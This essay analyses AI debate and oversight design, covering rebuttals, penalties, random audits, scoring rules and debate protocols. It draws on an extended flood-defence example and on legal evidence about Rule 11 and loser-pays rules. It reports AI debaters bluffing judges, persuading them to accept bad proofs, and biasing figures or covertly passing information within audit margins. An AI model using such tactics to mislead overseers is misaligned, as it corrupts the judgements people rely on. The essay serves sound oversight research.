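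The transcripts are less encouraging. The rebuttal did lead the weakened judge, which the critic had previously swayed easily, to look at the mathematics again. But the critic opened with much the same attacks as before, when it relied mostly on bluffs, so the prospect of a reply doesn't seem to have deterred it. The solver's replies also became more aggressive, with bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Kenton and colleagues treat the better rulings as tentative good news, but say the players' behaviour was not what they had hoped for.

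A rebuttal may have little to answer, as one of their sample debates shows. The solver had correctly found two numbers that satisfied an equation. The critic named no error but asked the judge to examine a derivative carefully. The solver replied that the derivative was standard and correct and called the critique baseless, and the weakened judge ruled in its favour. It isn't clear that the rebuttal made the difference, since the critique contained nothing to refute. B could copy the critic's tactic by urging the official to "look very carefully" at the soil survey without giving a figure.

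Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, tested rebuttals in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). To imitate the pressure of training without training the debaters, they generated many versions of each speech and favoured those that did best with a judge. In the main experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which cost about $500 per question. A weaker open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the chance that each solution was right. The researchers then measured how often the surviving solutions were actually right.

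The 28 questions came from three sets, chosen because Sonnet usually got them wrong:

| Task | Effect of adding a rebuttal on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | Higher |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Higher |
| Formal proofs (miniF2F, in the Lean language) | Lower |

On the proofs, the solver won more debates while its accuracy fell, which suggests that its rebuttals were persuading the judge to accept bad proofs. Arcadia Alignment saw the same pattern with several other debaters and judges. Debate also did better than giving the solver more room to think on the programming problems and puzzles, but it did worse on the proofs. With so few questions, though, the result for any one set could easily change. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable change when they removed rebuttals from their debates.

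The difference may come from how easily the judge could check a reply. The prompt for programming problems included an instruction for the solver to trace its code on any input that the critic said would break it, and a judge can follow a trace line by line. Without running the proof checker, which the judge couldn't do, it is much harder to tell whether a Lean command completes a proof. With the soil survey, a dispute about the map would be like the programming problems, and one about how an embankment behaves on clay would be more like the proofs.

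When debates included a rebuttal, selecting the most persuasive one from 20 samples made almost no difference, so an ordinary reply may be enough for an overseer. But this kind of selection is much weaker than long training, and training made the replies aggressive in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

### Who speaks last

Whoever speaks last can make a claim that nobody answers, as the back-stabbing critics in the Qwen experiment did. Giving A the last word stops B from doing this but lets A make unanswered claims of its own. A could claim in its rebuttal that contractors have already removed the clay, and B would have no chance to ask for proof. Telling the judge to ignore the speaking order doesn't help much here, because the judge still never hears B's answer.

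The overseer could have both sides submit their final statements at the same time, so that neither could wait for the other to commit to a position before attacking it. But either side could still make a new accusation in its final statement, and the other couldn't answer it. Simultaneous statements therefore work better for final positions than for new arguments.

In one workable order, B would make the challenge, A would rebut it, and B would respond only to factual claims A had raised for the first time. Both would then submit final figures simultaneously, and the judge would disregard any new accusation submitted with them. B's second turn takes time, so the overseer could skip it when A's rebuttal relies only on documents the judge already has.

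### How long a reply should be

Equal word limits for the challenge and the rebuttal favour whoever has the simpler claim. B can list five omissions in fifty words, and A might need fifty words to answer each one. The overseer could let A attach maps and calculations outside the limit, as long as A cites in the rebuttal the exact page or line the judge should check.

When there are several items, Cao and Sun suggest giving each advocate the same number of slots and reserving each slot for one particular result. If an advocate withholds a result, that slot stays empty. In their example, a fifth of the results are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the average is 5, but a reader who sees equal numbers of each gets 6.5. With reserved slots, the advocate who wants a high average fills a fifth of its slots and the other fills four-fifths, so the reader sees one 9 for every four 4s and gets an average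 of 5. If the advocates can transfer unused space to the results they favour, the average goes back to 6.5.

Similarly, the overseer could give each side fifty words per omission and not let either carry unused words over from one dispute to another. B then couldn't skim over four weak points in a few words and use the rest to frighten the official about the clay. Cao and Sun's model is about which results people show, not how they argue, so it supports this rule only by analogy.

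### Conceding part of the claim

Arcadia's prompts told both sides that they were "forbidden from conceding". This rule makes the debate vigorous, but it stops A from giving the most useful answer about the survey, which is that B is right about the clay and wrong about the 0.40.

One of Arcadia's programming problems shows what a debate without concessions can miss. The solver had guessed a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network. A critic tested it on three points in a line, starting from the middle. The critic said that the right answer was 4 and the formula gave 6, and the judge's confidence in the solution fell to zero. The right answer is 5, because the first move reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more moves on average. In another critique of the same formula, a critic calculated the right answer as 6 and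 concluded that the formula had passed the test, which left the judge 59% confident in the solution.

The first critic was right that the formula failed but wrong about the size of the error. B would make the same kind of mistake if it said that the maintenance record lowered the estimate to 0.40 when the record actually lowered it to 0.45. An honest solver would correct the 4 to 5 and admit that its formula was still wrong, but Arcadia's rules required the solver to deny everything.

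A has no reason to make such an admission if the penalty is the same as for losing. Suppose A loses 1 when the judge upholds a challenge but only 0.7 if it concedes beforehand. A should then concede whenever the judge is more than 70% likely to uphold the challenge. On the earlier figures, the judge upholds the challenge over the maintenance record 80% of the time, so A would concede that challenge but still contest the one over the survey. The smaller penalty reduces A's expected loss for omitting the record from 0.8 to 0.7, which slightly weakens A's incentive to include it. B should still earn its full reward when A concedes, or B would have reason to prefer that A contest the challenge.

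### Requiring a figure from both sides

The overseer can also require A to state its own estimate of the omission's effect. If B says that the maintenance record lowers the chance of success to 0.43 and A says 0.50, both figures are below the 0.60 threshold, so the judge can uphold the challenge without working out who is closer. With the survey, B's 0.40 and A's 0.66 are on opposite sides of the threshold, so the judge has to find out what they disagree about, which is the length of the clay.

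A tired judge might instead average 0.40 and 0.66 to get 0.53, so the official would turn down a plan it should approve. If B expects this, it has good reason to exaggerate even when A tells the truth. A would then need to claim at least 0.80 to raise the average to 0.60, and both sides' claims would move further from the evidence.

Adopting whichever figure is closer to the judge's own estimate would discourage wild claims but not smaller exaggerations. If A gives 0.66 and B gives 0.40, B wins only if the judge's estimate is below 0.53. If B gives 0.58 instead, it wins whenever the judge's estimate is below 0.62. B therefore does better by being moderate, but 0.58 still misleads the official into rejecting the plan, so the figures are more useful for finding the disagreement than for settling it.

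### The cost of listening

A rebuttal gives the judge more to read. Suppose it lowers the chance that the judge believes B's exaggeration about the survey from 0.20 to 0.08. Being misled leaves the official worse off by 0.06, so the expected benefit of the rebuttal is 0.12 × 0.06, or about 0.007. That is roughly 2% of the 0.40 that a successful plan gains. This easily justifies reading 150 words when the decision is about a flood defence, but it might not for an overseer with thousands of small decisions to make.

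The judge could save time by reading the challenge first and asking for a rebuttal only if it is inclined to uphold the challenge. On the earlier figures, the judge would believe the exaggeration about the survey only one time in five, so it could reject the challenge the other four times without hearing from A.

Scarce attention may even encourage disclosure. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) analyses senders who compete to inform a reader for whom attention takes effort. Together, competition and this effort can lead to fuller disclosure, since the reader can turn to a rival if one sender holds back. An official known to stop reading vague replies might get clearer ones. But the reader in that model chooses how closely to examine each source, which is harder for an official who doesn't know which page of a survey matters.

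### An adviser with something to hide

A can play down the maintenance record as easily as B can play up the survey. A might reply that the record describes old pumps, that new ones have solved the problem, and that the chance of success is really 0.63. If the judge can't check these claims, the rebuttal helps A get away with the omission the official most needs to know about.

Suppose such replies reduce B's chance of winning over the record from 0.80 to 0.60. The official loses 0.15 when a plan is wrongly approved, so allowing a reply adds an expected loss of 0.03 to each true challenge. It reduces the expected loss from each exaggerated challenge by only about 0.007. Hearing replies is therefore worthwhile only if B makes more than four exaggerated challenges for every true one. Better evidence in A's reply would change the balance, and so would a penalty for certifying a false reply,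 which Sanesi and Vaccari's result supports.

B faces no penalty in this example, so it still makes the true challenge, but the rebuttal makes B more likely to lose when it is right. If searching A's archive takes a lot of work, that may be enough to make B search less.

### A challenger with nothing to lose

Rebuttals alone will deter B only if they almost always work. With a reward of 1 for winning and 0.05 subtracted for effort, a 0.08 chance of winning the argument over the survey still gives B an expected gain of 0.03. B would stop trying only if A's rebuttals reduced that chance to below 0.05.

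A small penalty may be enough to close this gap. Without a rebuttal, the overseer needed a penalty of about 0.19 for each rejected challenge to keep B from gambling on the survey. With a rebuttal, a penalty of 0.04 would be enough. B would then find a challenge worthwhile at about a 9% chance of success instead of 20%, so it would still raise many honest doubts that the larger penalty would suppress. Nobody seems to have measured how much a rebuttal lowers an exaggerating challenger's chances in a dispute over omitted evidence, and the size of the penalty depends on that reduction.

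## The case for auditing challenges and paying for measured effect

A penalty makes B more careful about when to challenge, and a rebuttal makes some exaggerations harder to believe, but B still earns its reward by convincing a judge. An audit would tie the reward to how the omitted evidence changes the decision when people read it for themselves. B would be rewarded for raising a maintenance record that turns an approval into a rejection, but not for raising a soil survey that leaves the decision unchanged, regardless of how well it argued. Most overseers wouldn't have the resources to audit every challenge, so they would have to audit some at random and penalize proven exaggerations heavily enough to keep B honest in the rest.

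### Auditing the soil survey

Someone who has read the survey can't go back to judging the plan without it. Giacchetta and colleagues, who found that extra information can make people worse at spotting fraudulent emails, deal with this problem by giving each case to at least two people. One sees the extra information, the other doesn't, and the difference in their errors, averaged over many people, measures what the information was worth. An audit of B's challenge could work in much the same way:

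1. The auditor obtains the survey and confirms that A's file doesn't contain it.
2. The auditor recruits twenty judges who have heard nothing from either adviser. Ten of them, chosen at random, read A's file, and the other ten read the file and the survey.
3. Each judge, working alone, estimates the plan's chance of success and approves or rejects it.
4. The auditor compares the two groups. If the averages are 0.70 and 0.66, the survey lowered the estimate by 0.04, whereas B claimed 0.30. Both averages are above 0.60, so the survey wasn't material.

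Choosing at random which judges see the survey matters because if the more pessimistic judges got it, their pessimism would look like the survey's effect. The judges also need to resemble the person who will make the decision, since engineers might dismiss a patch of clay that would alarm an official.

Giacchetta and colleagues used cases with known answers, so they could tell whether information improved a decision. Nobody will know for years whether the flood defence works, so this audit can show only whether the survey changes decisions. Judges might therefore count a harmless document as material because its title is frightening. Choosing judges who understand embankments would reduce that risk, and the overseer could test the judges on old plans whose outcomes it knows.

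An audit can assess several omissions together. If A left out three documents that each lower the estimate by 0.04, the second group can read all three, and its average should be near 0.58.

### Noise and repeated runs

Judges who read the same file will still disagree. Suppose their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.10. With ten judges in each group, the measured effect has a standard error of about 0.045, so the measured drop from an audit of the survey could easily be 0.00 or 0.08 instead of 0.04. The audit is accurate enough to refute B's claim of 0.30, but not to show whether the survey has any effect.

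Ten judges a side would almost always correctly classify the maintenance record as material, because it lowers the estimate by 0.25 and a drop of 0.10 is enough to reach the threshold. But if a document lowered the estimate to 0.58, the same number of judges would wrongly classify it as immaterial about one time in three. Reducing that error rate to about 2% would take 200 judges a side.

Four hundred engineers would cost too much for most decisions. AI judges are cheaper, and the auditor can run the same model afresh with and without the survey, which removes differences between judges. But repeated runs only average out random errors. They won't correct a mistake the model makes every time, such as one about how soft clay behaves.

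Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on the harm that relying on such estimates can do, and that limit depends on the average size of the errors. An error does no harm if it doesn't change what the overseer does. An error of 0.03 about the maintenance record would not change the ruling, but the same error about the document at 0.58 could reverse it.

### How often to audit

Suppose a material omission earns B 10, and B can expect to gain *g* by exaggerating an immaterial one if nobody audits the challenge. If an audit exposes the exaggeration, B gets no reward and pays a fine *F*. When the overseer audits a share *q* of challenges, exaggerating is worth

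(1 − *q*)*g* − *qF*

on average. B could get zero by keeping quiet, so honesty pays if this is zero or less, which means

*q* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *F*)

If *g* is 6, the overseer needs to audit one challenge in three when the fine is 12, and one in ten when the fine is 54. This assumes that B can't predict which challenges the overseer will audit and that audits catch every exaggeration. If audits catch only 80% of exaggerations, the rates rise to about 42% and 12.5%.

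An audit that checks only part of a challenge is less likely to catch a false statement. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models AI agents that justify their actions to one another, with random audits that check a few of the claims in each justification. Suppose B's challenge depends on five statements, one of them false. An audit that checks two at random has a 40% chance of finding the false one. To deter B, the overseer would then have to audit five challenges in six with a fine of 12, or one in four with a fine of 54.

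The overseer could also drop the fine by paying B only for audited challenges and dividing the measured value by the audit rate. The maintenance record is worth 0.15 to the official. With one audit in ten, B would get 1.5 if its challenge were audited and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.15 whatever B says about the record. B would still have a reason to exaggerate if it wanted the plan turned down regardless of payment. Trivial challenges would also earn a little from lucky audits, so the overseer would probably need a small charge to discourage them.

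### When the audit convicts an honest challenger

Suppose B makes a true challenge that should earn it *v* = 10, but audits wrongly convict honest challengers 5% of the time. A wrong conviction takes away the reward and adds the fine, so B expects to lose

*q* × 0.05 × (*v* + *F*)

which is about 0.37 with the smaller fine and 0.32 with the larger one. The table shows how this loss changes if the audits are more or less accurate.

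| Fine | Audit rate | Loss if 2.5% of audits wrongly convict | Loss if 5% do | Loss if 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 in 3 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 54 | 1 in 10 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Making the fine four and a half times as large changes B's expected loss by only 0.05, while halving the audit's error rate halves that loss. A larger fine lets the overseer audit less often, so wrong convictions become rarer almost as fast as the fine grows. With a very large fine, B would still expect to lose about 0.05 × 6 = 0.30. The overseer can therefore help honest challengers more by improving the audit than by adjusting the fine.

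The averages don't reflect a difference in risk, however. Under the smaller fine, one honest challenger in 60 loses 22, whereas under the larger fine, one in 200 loses 64. If a cautious adviser takes a fine of 12 at face value but treats a fine of 54 as if it were 108, its expected loss under the larger fine rises from 0.32 to about 0.59, and it would do better under the smaller one.

If every adviser were that cautious, the overseer could audit only one challenge in 19 and bring the loss back to about 0.31. But the audit rate has to deter the boldest exaggerator, so if some advisers are bold, the overseer can't reduce it, and cautious honest advisers are worse off.

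Economists who study tax enforcement have found that, in very general circumstances, a government should audit some returns at random and reward taxpayers whose returns prove truthful. A bonus of about 1.2 for each challenge that an audit confirms would offset honest B's expected loss under the smaller fine. Under the larger fine, the bonus would need to be about 3.4.

### Large fines and rare audits

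The idea of catching fewer offenders but punishing them more heavily comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit offences when they expect to gain more from them than from other uses of their time. Convicting more offenders takes police, courts and equipment, whereas a larger fine costs the state little. Later economists concluded that if people care only about the average result, the state should set fines as high as offenders can pay and catch few of them.

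Becker also asks how many offences society should permit, since preventing all of them would cost too much. An overseer must likewise decide how much exaggeration to permit. Suppose that without audits B would make one exaggerated challenge for each true one, and that the judge would believe a fifth of the exaggerations, with each one believed costing the official 0.06. Deterring them all would save 0.012 per true challenge. Auditing one challenge in ten would then be worthwhile if an audit cost less than 0.12, and auditing one in three only if it cost less than 0.036.

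By this arithmetic, frequent small fines and rare large ones deter equally well. But according to Becker, people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the chance of conviction has more effect than changing the punishment. A model in training would probably respond the same way, because it learns from the penalties it actually receives. With a fine of 5,994, auditing one challenge in a thousand would be enough in theory, but B might exaggerate hundreds of times before it was audited.

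Other economists made the audit part of the contract. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) credits Townsend with a 1979 study of loans in which the lender must pay to verify the borrower's return. In 1987, Border and Sobel chose payments and audit probabilities together to stop people from understating their wealth.

It makes sense to choose the audits and the reward together because the reward determines how much B gains by exaggerating. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) compares rules for dividing a limited sum among people who may inflate their claims. One rule gives everyone an equal share, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. This rule needs the fewest expected audits to make honesty a best policy, because a higher claim brings the least extra money. Dividing the sum in proportion to the claims makes exaggeration more profitable.

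A flat reward of 10 for any material omission would remove B's gain from exaggerating how bad the maintenance record is, but B would still gain by making the survey sound material. The result also assumes that audits never make mistakes.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, analyse programmes such as US Supplemental Security Income, which gives monthly cash only to people who claim less than $2,000 in countable assets. Their audit rate is the profit from lying that the overseer wants to remove, divided by the total penalty. If lying should earn nothing, and liars who are caught must return their gain *g* and pay a fine *F*, the rate is *g*/(*g* + *F*). They mention that drivers who evade a toll in Virginia owe the toll plus a fee of up to $100. With a $5 toll and the full fee, catching one evader in 21 would be enough to remove the profit from evasion.

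Higher penalties and cheaper audits provably never leave the overseer worse off in a model where audits never convict an honest person. The result therefore doesn't justify very large fines when 5% of audits convict an honest person.

### When there is a limit on the fine

If B can lose only its reward, *F* is zero and the formula requires the overseer to audit every challenge. This could happen in training if scores can't go below zero.

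It could also happen because the audit comes too late. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) points out that auditing after the overseer has allocated something allows only limited punishment. It cites Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), who studied free audits of this kind, and Li (2020), who studied costly ones. If the official rejects the plan before auditing B's challenge, B already has the decision it wanted. Auditing first lets the official withhold that decision as well as the reward.

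Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out the best audits when the penalty has a limit. In their example, students report their own scores on a home exam, from 0 to 1, and the teacher can retest some of them under supervision. The teacher sets a cutoff *c*. Anyone who reports *c* or less gets a grade of *c* without a test. A student who reports a higher score *r* faces a test with probability

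(*r* − *c*)/(*r* + *M*)

and gets −*M* if the test shows that the report was false. A liar stands to gain *r* − *c* over the guaranteed grade, or to end up *r* + *M* below the grade they claimed, so this is the earlier formula again.

With a cutoff of 0.2 and no grades below zero, the teacher tests a student who reports 0.4 half the time and one who reports 0.8 three-quarters of the time. If grades can go as low as −1, those rates fall to one in seven and one in three. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can do better on both testing and overgrading, provided that honesty is always a best policy and honest students never get less than they deserve. If scores were distributed as they are in a US college admission test, the teacher could test 20% of students and overgrade by less than 5% of the grade on average, even without negative grades.

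Unlike a student, who reports one exam score, B can make a hundred challenges. If each trivial challenge earned the guaranteed grade of 0.2, B would make as many as it could. The overseer should therefore give B the guaranteed grade once per file, whether or not B challenges anything.

### Which challenges to audit

The audit rate should rise with what B could gain. With a fine of 12, the overseer needs to audit one in seven challenges where exaggerating would gain B 2, and half of those where it would gain B 12. Das and colleagues show that everyone who lies makes the false claim with the highest expected gain, given the risk of an audit. So if the overseer checks claims of a 0.10 drop carefully and claims of a 0.30 drop rarely, B will claim 0.30.

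The overseer can also use A's rebuttal to choose which challenges to audit, concentrating on disputes like the one over the survey, where the advisers' figures lead to different decisions.

But if the overseer audited only disputed challenges, B could exaggerate safely whenever A was unlikely to notice. A could also dispute every challenge, exposing B to audits that might wrongly find that it exaggerated. To discourage both, the overseer could audit a few undisputed challenges at random and penalize A when an audit it triggered supports B.

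### Scoring a stated probability

The overseer could ask B to estimate how likely an audit is to find the omission material, instead of penalizing B only when an audit finds against it. It could then penalize B by the square of the difference between its estimate and the audit's result, counting a material omission as 1 and an immaterial one as 0.

Suppose B thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the audit will find the survey material. If it reports 0.2, it loses 0.64 one time in five and 0.04 the rest of the time, an average of 0.16. If it reports 0.9, it expects to lose 0.65. In general, an adviser that believes *p* and reports *r* expects to lose

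*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

which is lowest when *r* equals *p*. A rule that makes the honest report the best one is called a proper scoring rule. It lets B raise doubtful evidence by reporting 0.2 instead of keeping quiet, provided that B has a sensible probability to report, which isn't guaranteed for an AI model.

The rule works less well if B also benefits when the official believes a higher figure. Overstating the probability by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected loss. If every extra 0.1 gains B 0.02, B does best to overstate by 0.1. Doubling the charge would halve the exaggeration but wouldn't eliminate it.

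Meir and colleagues show that scoring the audited reports and taking B's word for the rest fails if unaudited advisers earn more for higher reports. Under the squared-error version they analyse, the overseer would have to audit every adviser to keep them honest.

In their simplest solution, B reports a probability *r* and faces an audit with that same probability. If there is no audit, B earns *r* + 1/4. If there is one, B earns 2*s* − 3/4, where *s* is the result, whatever B reported. Averaged over both possibilities, B expects

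1/4 + 2*rp* − *r*²

which is again highest when *r* equals *p*. An adviser that believes 0.2 expects 0.29 from reporting 0.2 and −0.20 from reporting 0.9. The difference of 0.49 is the same as when the overseer audits and scores every report, but here an honest report of 0.2 leads to an audit only one time in five.

This method works with noisy audits as long as they are right on average. One drawback is that B earns 1/4 even when it reports zero, so the overseer should again pay that amount once per file. Another is that B's score must be able to fall to −3/4.

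### Debates in which the judge checks every objection

Some theoretical versions of AI debate check every objection, which is practical because the first objection ends the debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes one protocol in which one debater sets out its reasoning in full and the other points to a supposed mistake. The judge checks only that step, and whichever debater was right about it wins. A critic that makes a false objection loses, so it has no incentive to bluff.

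They describe a version for questions of human judgement, using a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The first debater has to exclude studies with clear flaws and state how likely a person is to agree that each flaw exists. Suppose it excludes a study, puts that likelihood at 3/4, and the critic objects. Human raters then look at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. Otherwise the critic wins.

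This dispute is about an omission, which is unusual in work on debate. The critic only has to point to the excluded study and never says how much it matters, so it cannot exaggerate its relevance. However, the first debater must announce what it excludes, whereas A left out the soil survey without telling anyone.

The number of ratings required doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can be enormous. If a small change in people's judgements changes the chance of a given final answer by no more than the same amount, the stated probability must be within 1/600 of the raters' verdict. Checking this takes about 20 million ratings under the published formula. If the chance can change by ten times as much, the formula requires a hundred times as many ratings. The proof requires these figures, but a practical audit would accept a much wider margin.

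The proof also treats human judgement as the standard of truth and assumes that the debaters can predict it accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the raters are wrong about some questions, as raters who don't understand clay might be about the survey.

Even a narrow margin leaves room for small distortions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can bias its figures slightly without affecting its chance of winning. It also shows that if a debater uses this freedom to convey information about a question the judge wasn't asked to decide, the amount it conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

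B could use the same freedom to make every omission sound a little worse than it is. Holland and colleagues add a test for discrepancies that persist over several rounds. An overseer could likewise track B's average error over its last fifty audited challenges, since honest errors should roughly cancel out, while deliberate ones would all overstate the omission's importance.

### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

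A critic may also have good reason to doubt an argument without knowing which part of it is false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for this situation. One debater, Alice, supports her claim with smaller claims. The other, Bob, can either choose one of those smaller claims to examine further or object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Alice loses if that objection is correct.

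Suppose both sides agree that a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on the subject support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has slightly more than a one-in-four chance of finding an error. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one error is enough to remove the majority, and a random check might have only a one-in-50 chance of finding it.

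The protocol therefore sets a limit on sensitivity. Li and colleagues' measure of sensitivity is 4 for a claim supported by two-thirds of the papers, and *n* for a claim that needs *n* smaller claims to all be true. Bob wins with this objection only if a calculation shows that Alice has exceeded the limit, so he gains nothing by exaggerating.

If Alice stays within the limit, Bob picks one of her smaller claims at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. Alice then has to support that claim in the same way, and this continues until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. If each of three levels has 99 smaller claims and a sensitivity of 4, there are about 970,000 claims at the bottom. One run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false top-level claim, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching it.

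Li and colleagues prove that, for arguments of this kind, no protocol whose only access to human judgement is through questions can do much better. They also prove that following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. An earlier protocol for the same class of problems guaranteed only that Bob had some winning reply to each dishonest strategy, and that reply could depend on the strategy in complicated ways.

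A similar objection would give B an honest way to raise the three small omissions. B could say that A's case is close enough to the threshold for a few minor documents to overturn it, without calling any one of them decisive. But this objection can also defeat true claims. If 50 of the 99 papers really do support the claim, Alice loses even though she is right, and the official could turn down a plan with a true 0.61 chance of success for the same reason. The official would do better to treat a successful objection as grounds for an audit than for turning down the plan.

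## Whether penalties silence true challenges

Defenders of penalties expect them to deter the weakest challenges first, while critics expect cautious or poor challengers to give up however good their cases are. Both can happen at once, and it is hard to tell the two effects apart from the figures people usually collect.

Suppose B would make 100 true challenges and 100 exaggerated ones without a penalty. As before, the judge upholds 80% of the true challenges and 20% of the exaggerated ones. A well-aimed penalty stops only exaggerated challenges, while a clumsy one stops more of them but also stops some true challenges.

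| Penalty | True challenges made | Exaggerated challenges made | Share upheld | True challenges silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| Well-aimed | 100 | 35 | 64% | 0 |
| Clumsy | 60 | 10 | 71% | 40 |

On the flood-defence figures, the clumsy penalty silences 40 challenges that would have saved the official about 4.8, and prevents 90 exaggerations that would have cost only about 1.1. It looks like the better choice only if we judge it by the number of challenges and the success rate. Most of the field evidence on penalties comes from lawsuits and consists of figures like those in the middle columns, usually without the figures in the last column.

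### Rule 11 and civil-rights plaintiffs

The 1983 version of Rule 11 made sanctions mandatory until 1993. Critics said it burdened civil-rights plaintiffs most, because their lawyers often argue for changes in the law and might drop arguable claims for fear of a fine. *FJC Directions* (1991), published by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, reports a study of this complaint that used court records, published opinions and a survey of judges.

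The researchers searched the records of 55,328 recent civil cases in five districts and found 980 in which someone had sought a sanction or a judge had raised one. Opponents invoked the rule more often in civil-rights cases. In Arizona, for example, the researchers estimated that it would come up in 6.9% of them, compared with 3.4% of contract cases and 2.3% of injury cases. But when judges ruled, they sanctioned civil-rights plaintiffs who had lawyers less often than they sanctioned everyone else.

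| District | Civil-rights plaintiffs with lawyers | All other litigants and cases |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 7% | 28% |
| District of Columbia | 12% | 22% |
| Northern Georgia | 17% | 28% |
| Eastern Michigan | 26% | 32% |
| Western Texas | 23% | 33% |

Some of these rates rest on very few rulings. Arizona's judges imposed only six sanctions in civil-rights cases, and only one of them fell on a plaintiff with a lawyer. The left-hand column would also look much the same if frightened lawyers had brought only their safest civil-rights cases, because judges would have found less to punish.

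One of the researchers, Thomas Willging, read the file of every civil-rights case that had ended in a sanction in the five districts. He concluded that judges hadn't punished any good-faith argument for changing the law. The sanctioned lawyers had mostly ignored or not known about precedents against them. This suggests that careful lawyers had little to fear. But it is one person's reading, and careful lawyers may not have known that their risk was low.

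Judges sometimes punished people who were right. In 19% of the published appeals that overturned a sanction, the higher court disagreed with the lower one about the underlying claim. The Federal Judicial Center calls these cases scarce but particularly troublesome. In the flood-defence example, the equivalent would be B raising the maintenance record, losing, and being penalised for a challenge that a better judge would have upheld.

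The survey went to every federal district judge in November 1990, and 564 completed it. About 41% of those who gave an opinion thought that groundless litigation had eased since 1983, and about 43% saw no change. Only 5% thought that the rule had held back the development of the law. But judges are badly placed to assess that effect, because they don't see the cases that lawyers advised clients not to bring.

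They were better placed to see how opponents used the rule. 95% said that at least some requests for sanctions were themselves groundless, and 31% said that many or most were. About half rated prompt rulings on motions to dismiss as "very effective" against groundless litigation, compared with 23% for Rule 11 sanctions. Judges use those rulings far more often, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an overseer could try rejecting weak challenges quickly before it tries punishing them, because a quick rejection takes less time and gives an honest challenger little to fear.

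If harsh penalties had been holding back many bad claims, judges should have noticed a large increase after Rule 11 became milder in 1993. *District judges surveyed re Rule 11* (2005) quotes a later survey in which 54% of district judges said that the amount of groundless litigation had stayed about the same during their time on the bench, 19% said it had fallen, and 7% said it had grown. These are impressions from judges who had served for different lengths of time, but they give no sign of a large increase.

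### Florida's malpractice experiment

Florida offers a cleaner comparison because it introduced a penalty and later removed it. For injuries between July 1980 and October 1985, whoever lost a medical malpractice lawsuit had to pay the winner's legal costs. The state's doctors had lobbied for the law to discourage weak claims. By 1985 they were lobbying for its repeal, after a doctor who lost a case faced a multimillion-dollar bill for the patient's lawyers.

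Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that under the loser-pays rule patients won more often at trial, received larger jury awards and settled for larger sums. The average judgment rose from about $25,000 to about $69,000. Hughes and Snyder argue that these results could occur together only if the claims that reached settlement or trial had become better overall. In a 1990 article, they had found that patients dropped a larger share of claims early under the rule, which is consistent with this explanation.

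It is also consistent with another explanation, as they acknowledged. Legal costs per case went up under the rule, which may have driven away people with minor injuries, whether or not a doctor had been negligent. Average awards would rise whether the rule deterred weak claims or small ones. Patients who gave up sound claims worth $10,000 would be missing from the data, as would patients who had no claim.

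Loser-pays rules can also change which cases go to trial, so awards before and after the switch may come from different kinds of cases. Helland and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, dealt with this by assuming the worst case. If 100 claims reach trial under the loser-pays rule and only 80 would have done so otherwise, they assume the 20 extra claims won the 20 largest awards, remove those, and compare the remaining 80 with trials under the ordinary rule. The median jury award was still higher under loser-pays. The average settlement was higher too, but not under their most extreme assumptions about which claims people dropped or took to trial.

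Helland and Yoon's data also make it less clear whether the loser-pays rule led patients to drop more claims. Patients dropped 32.9% of claims under that rule and 35.6% under the ordinary one, the opposite of what the 1990 article had found. These are raw shares, not adjusted for differences between the cases, and Helland and Yoon used a longer period and a stricter way of deciding which rule applied to each case. Still, even the most visible sign of deterrence in Florida is in dispute.

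The timing of lawsuits is more revealing. Among patients injured in 1984 who sued in 1985, filings jumped in August and September, just before the loser-pays rule lapsed. These patients seem to have wanted the rule to apply, presumably because they expected to win and have the doctor pay their costs. A smaller rush of filings came in 1980, apparently from people who wanted to sue before the rule began. So the rule attracted some claimants and repelled others, much as Polinsky and Rubinfeld's model predicts when a reward for winning accompanies a penalty for losing. Nobody knows how many of the people it repelled had been harmed by a negligent doctor.

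Florida's insurers had to report every claim they closed, including those that never reached a court, so the records cover patients who complained and then gave up, but not patients who never complained. The law also excused insolvent losers from paying, which makes Florida a poor test of what happens to people who can't afford to lose.

England later tried something like the reverse. In 2010 one of its two courts for intellectual property cases capped the costs a winner could recover at £50,000, while the other kept the full loser-pays rule. In *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation* (2021), Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues compared the two courts using more than 2,000 case files from 2007 to 2013. Patent claims increased at the court with the cap. Smaller plaintiffs there settled more often and won less often than before.

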